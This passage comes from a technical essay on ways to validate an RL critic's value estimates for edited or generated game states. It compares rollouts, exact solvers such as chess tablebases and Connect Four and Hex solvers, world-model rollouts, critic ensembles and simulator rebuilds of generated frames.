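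The critic was probably somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the ranking used to judge it came from only three continuations per state. If two states have success rates of 50% and 60%, a ranking based on three continuations from each will be wrong in 37% of the cases where the results differ.

### When rollouts are impossible

Sometimes an analyst has the critic but can't run the agent or its environment. In a board game, a deep search can replace the rollouts, as in the attack on Go networks, but it estimates the value under strong play rather than the agent's own play.

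Exact solvers remove the uncertainty about best play. An endgame tablebase lists the result under perfect play for every chess position with about seven pieces or fewer. If an edit removes a piece, the new position may be in the tablebase when the original is not, so only the new position has an exact value.

Some smaller games have solvers for every position. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, use them to measure the error in a network's value estimate separately from regret, which is the value the agent loses by choosing its move instead of the best one. If a win is worth 1 and a draw 0, a player who could win but chooses a move that leads to a draw has a regret of 1. A rise in regret after an edit would be a sign of policy failure.

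Their Connect Four solver gives both the winner and the number of moves left, while their solver for Hex, a game about connecting two sides of a board, gives only the winner. The number of moves matters if the critic discounts future rewards, because a quick win is then worth more than a slow one. But an exact solver, like a deep search, doesn't give the true value under the agent's own policy.

For other environments, an analyst can run the policy inside a world model, but the model may be least accurate about what the edit introduced. Gao and colleagues' model predicted the next observation exactly in 99.7% of cases where it followed from what the agent had already seen, but in only 26% of cases where new objects came into view. If errors at different steps were independent, the model would predict 50 familiar steps in a row exactly 86% of the time, but three steps in a row with new objects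 less than 2% of the time. Inexact predictions can still be useful. Choosing actions by the critic's estimates for the predicted states raised the agent's success rate from 56.9% to 66.4%, compared with 70.4% when the critic evaluated the real next states.

World-model rollouts are often short and end with the critic's estimate of the last state. Any error in that estimate carries back into the result, as it does in bootstrapping, so these rollouts are unsuitable as an independent check.

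A critic ensemble is the easiest substitute to run. The analyst trains several critics and treats disagreement between them as a sign of error. But disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all the critics share. If they all overestimate a state by 0.3, and each also has its own error of about 0.05, their estimates will differ by only about 0.05 because the shared error cancels. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *CARE-VI* about a pair of critics used in training.

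Strong disagreement between critics is therefore a good reason to distrust a counterfactual state, but close agreement is weak evidence for it, especially if the critics learned from the same games. Zou and colleagues partly allow for this by adding a minimum uncertainty that applies even when the critics agree perfectly, and they check this minimum on separate data. An analyst could set such a minimum by measuring the ensemble's errors on edited states where rollouts are possible, though it would still be a guess for other kinds of edit.

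### Frames with no simulator state

A frame from a generator is the hardest case because it is only an image, with no state to load, so neither the agent nor a search can continue from it. A world model that accepts images could, but if it learned from the same recordings as the generator, it has no examples of what happens after an unusual scene. An ensemble can evaluate the frame, but its members can share the same errors.

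The best option is to rebuild the scene in the simulator. The analyst lists the objects in the generated frame, places them in the game, renders the scene and runs the critic on the resulting image. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 for the query state, 0.8 for the generated frame and 0.55 for the rebuilt scene. Most of the rise then came from something in the generated image that the game did not reproduce, and rollouts can test only the remaining 0.05. By the earlier formula, detecting a difference that small could take more than 6,000 rollouts per state.

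A rebuilt scene also needs details that a frame doesn't show, such as the time until the next enemy appears. If several simulator states match the same image, the analyst can run rollouts from a range of them and report how much the mean return varies. If no simulator state matches, as with the Seaquest frame that contained two submarines, rollouts can't test the estimate.
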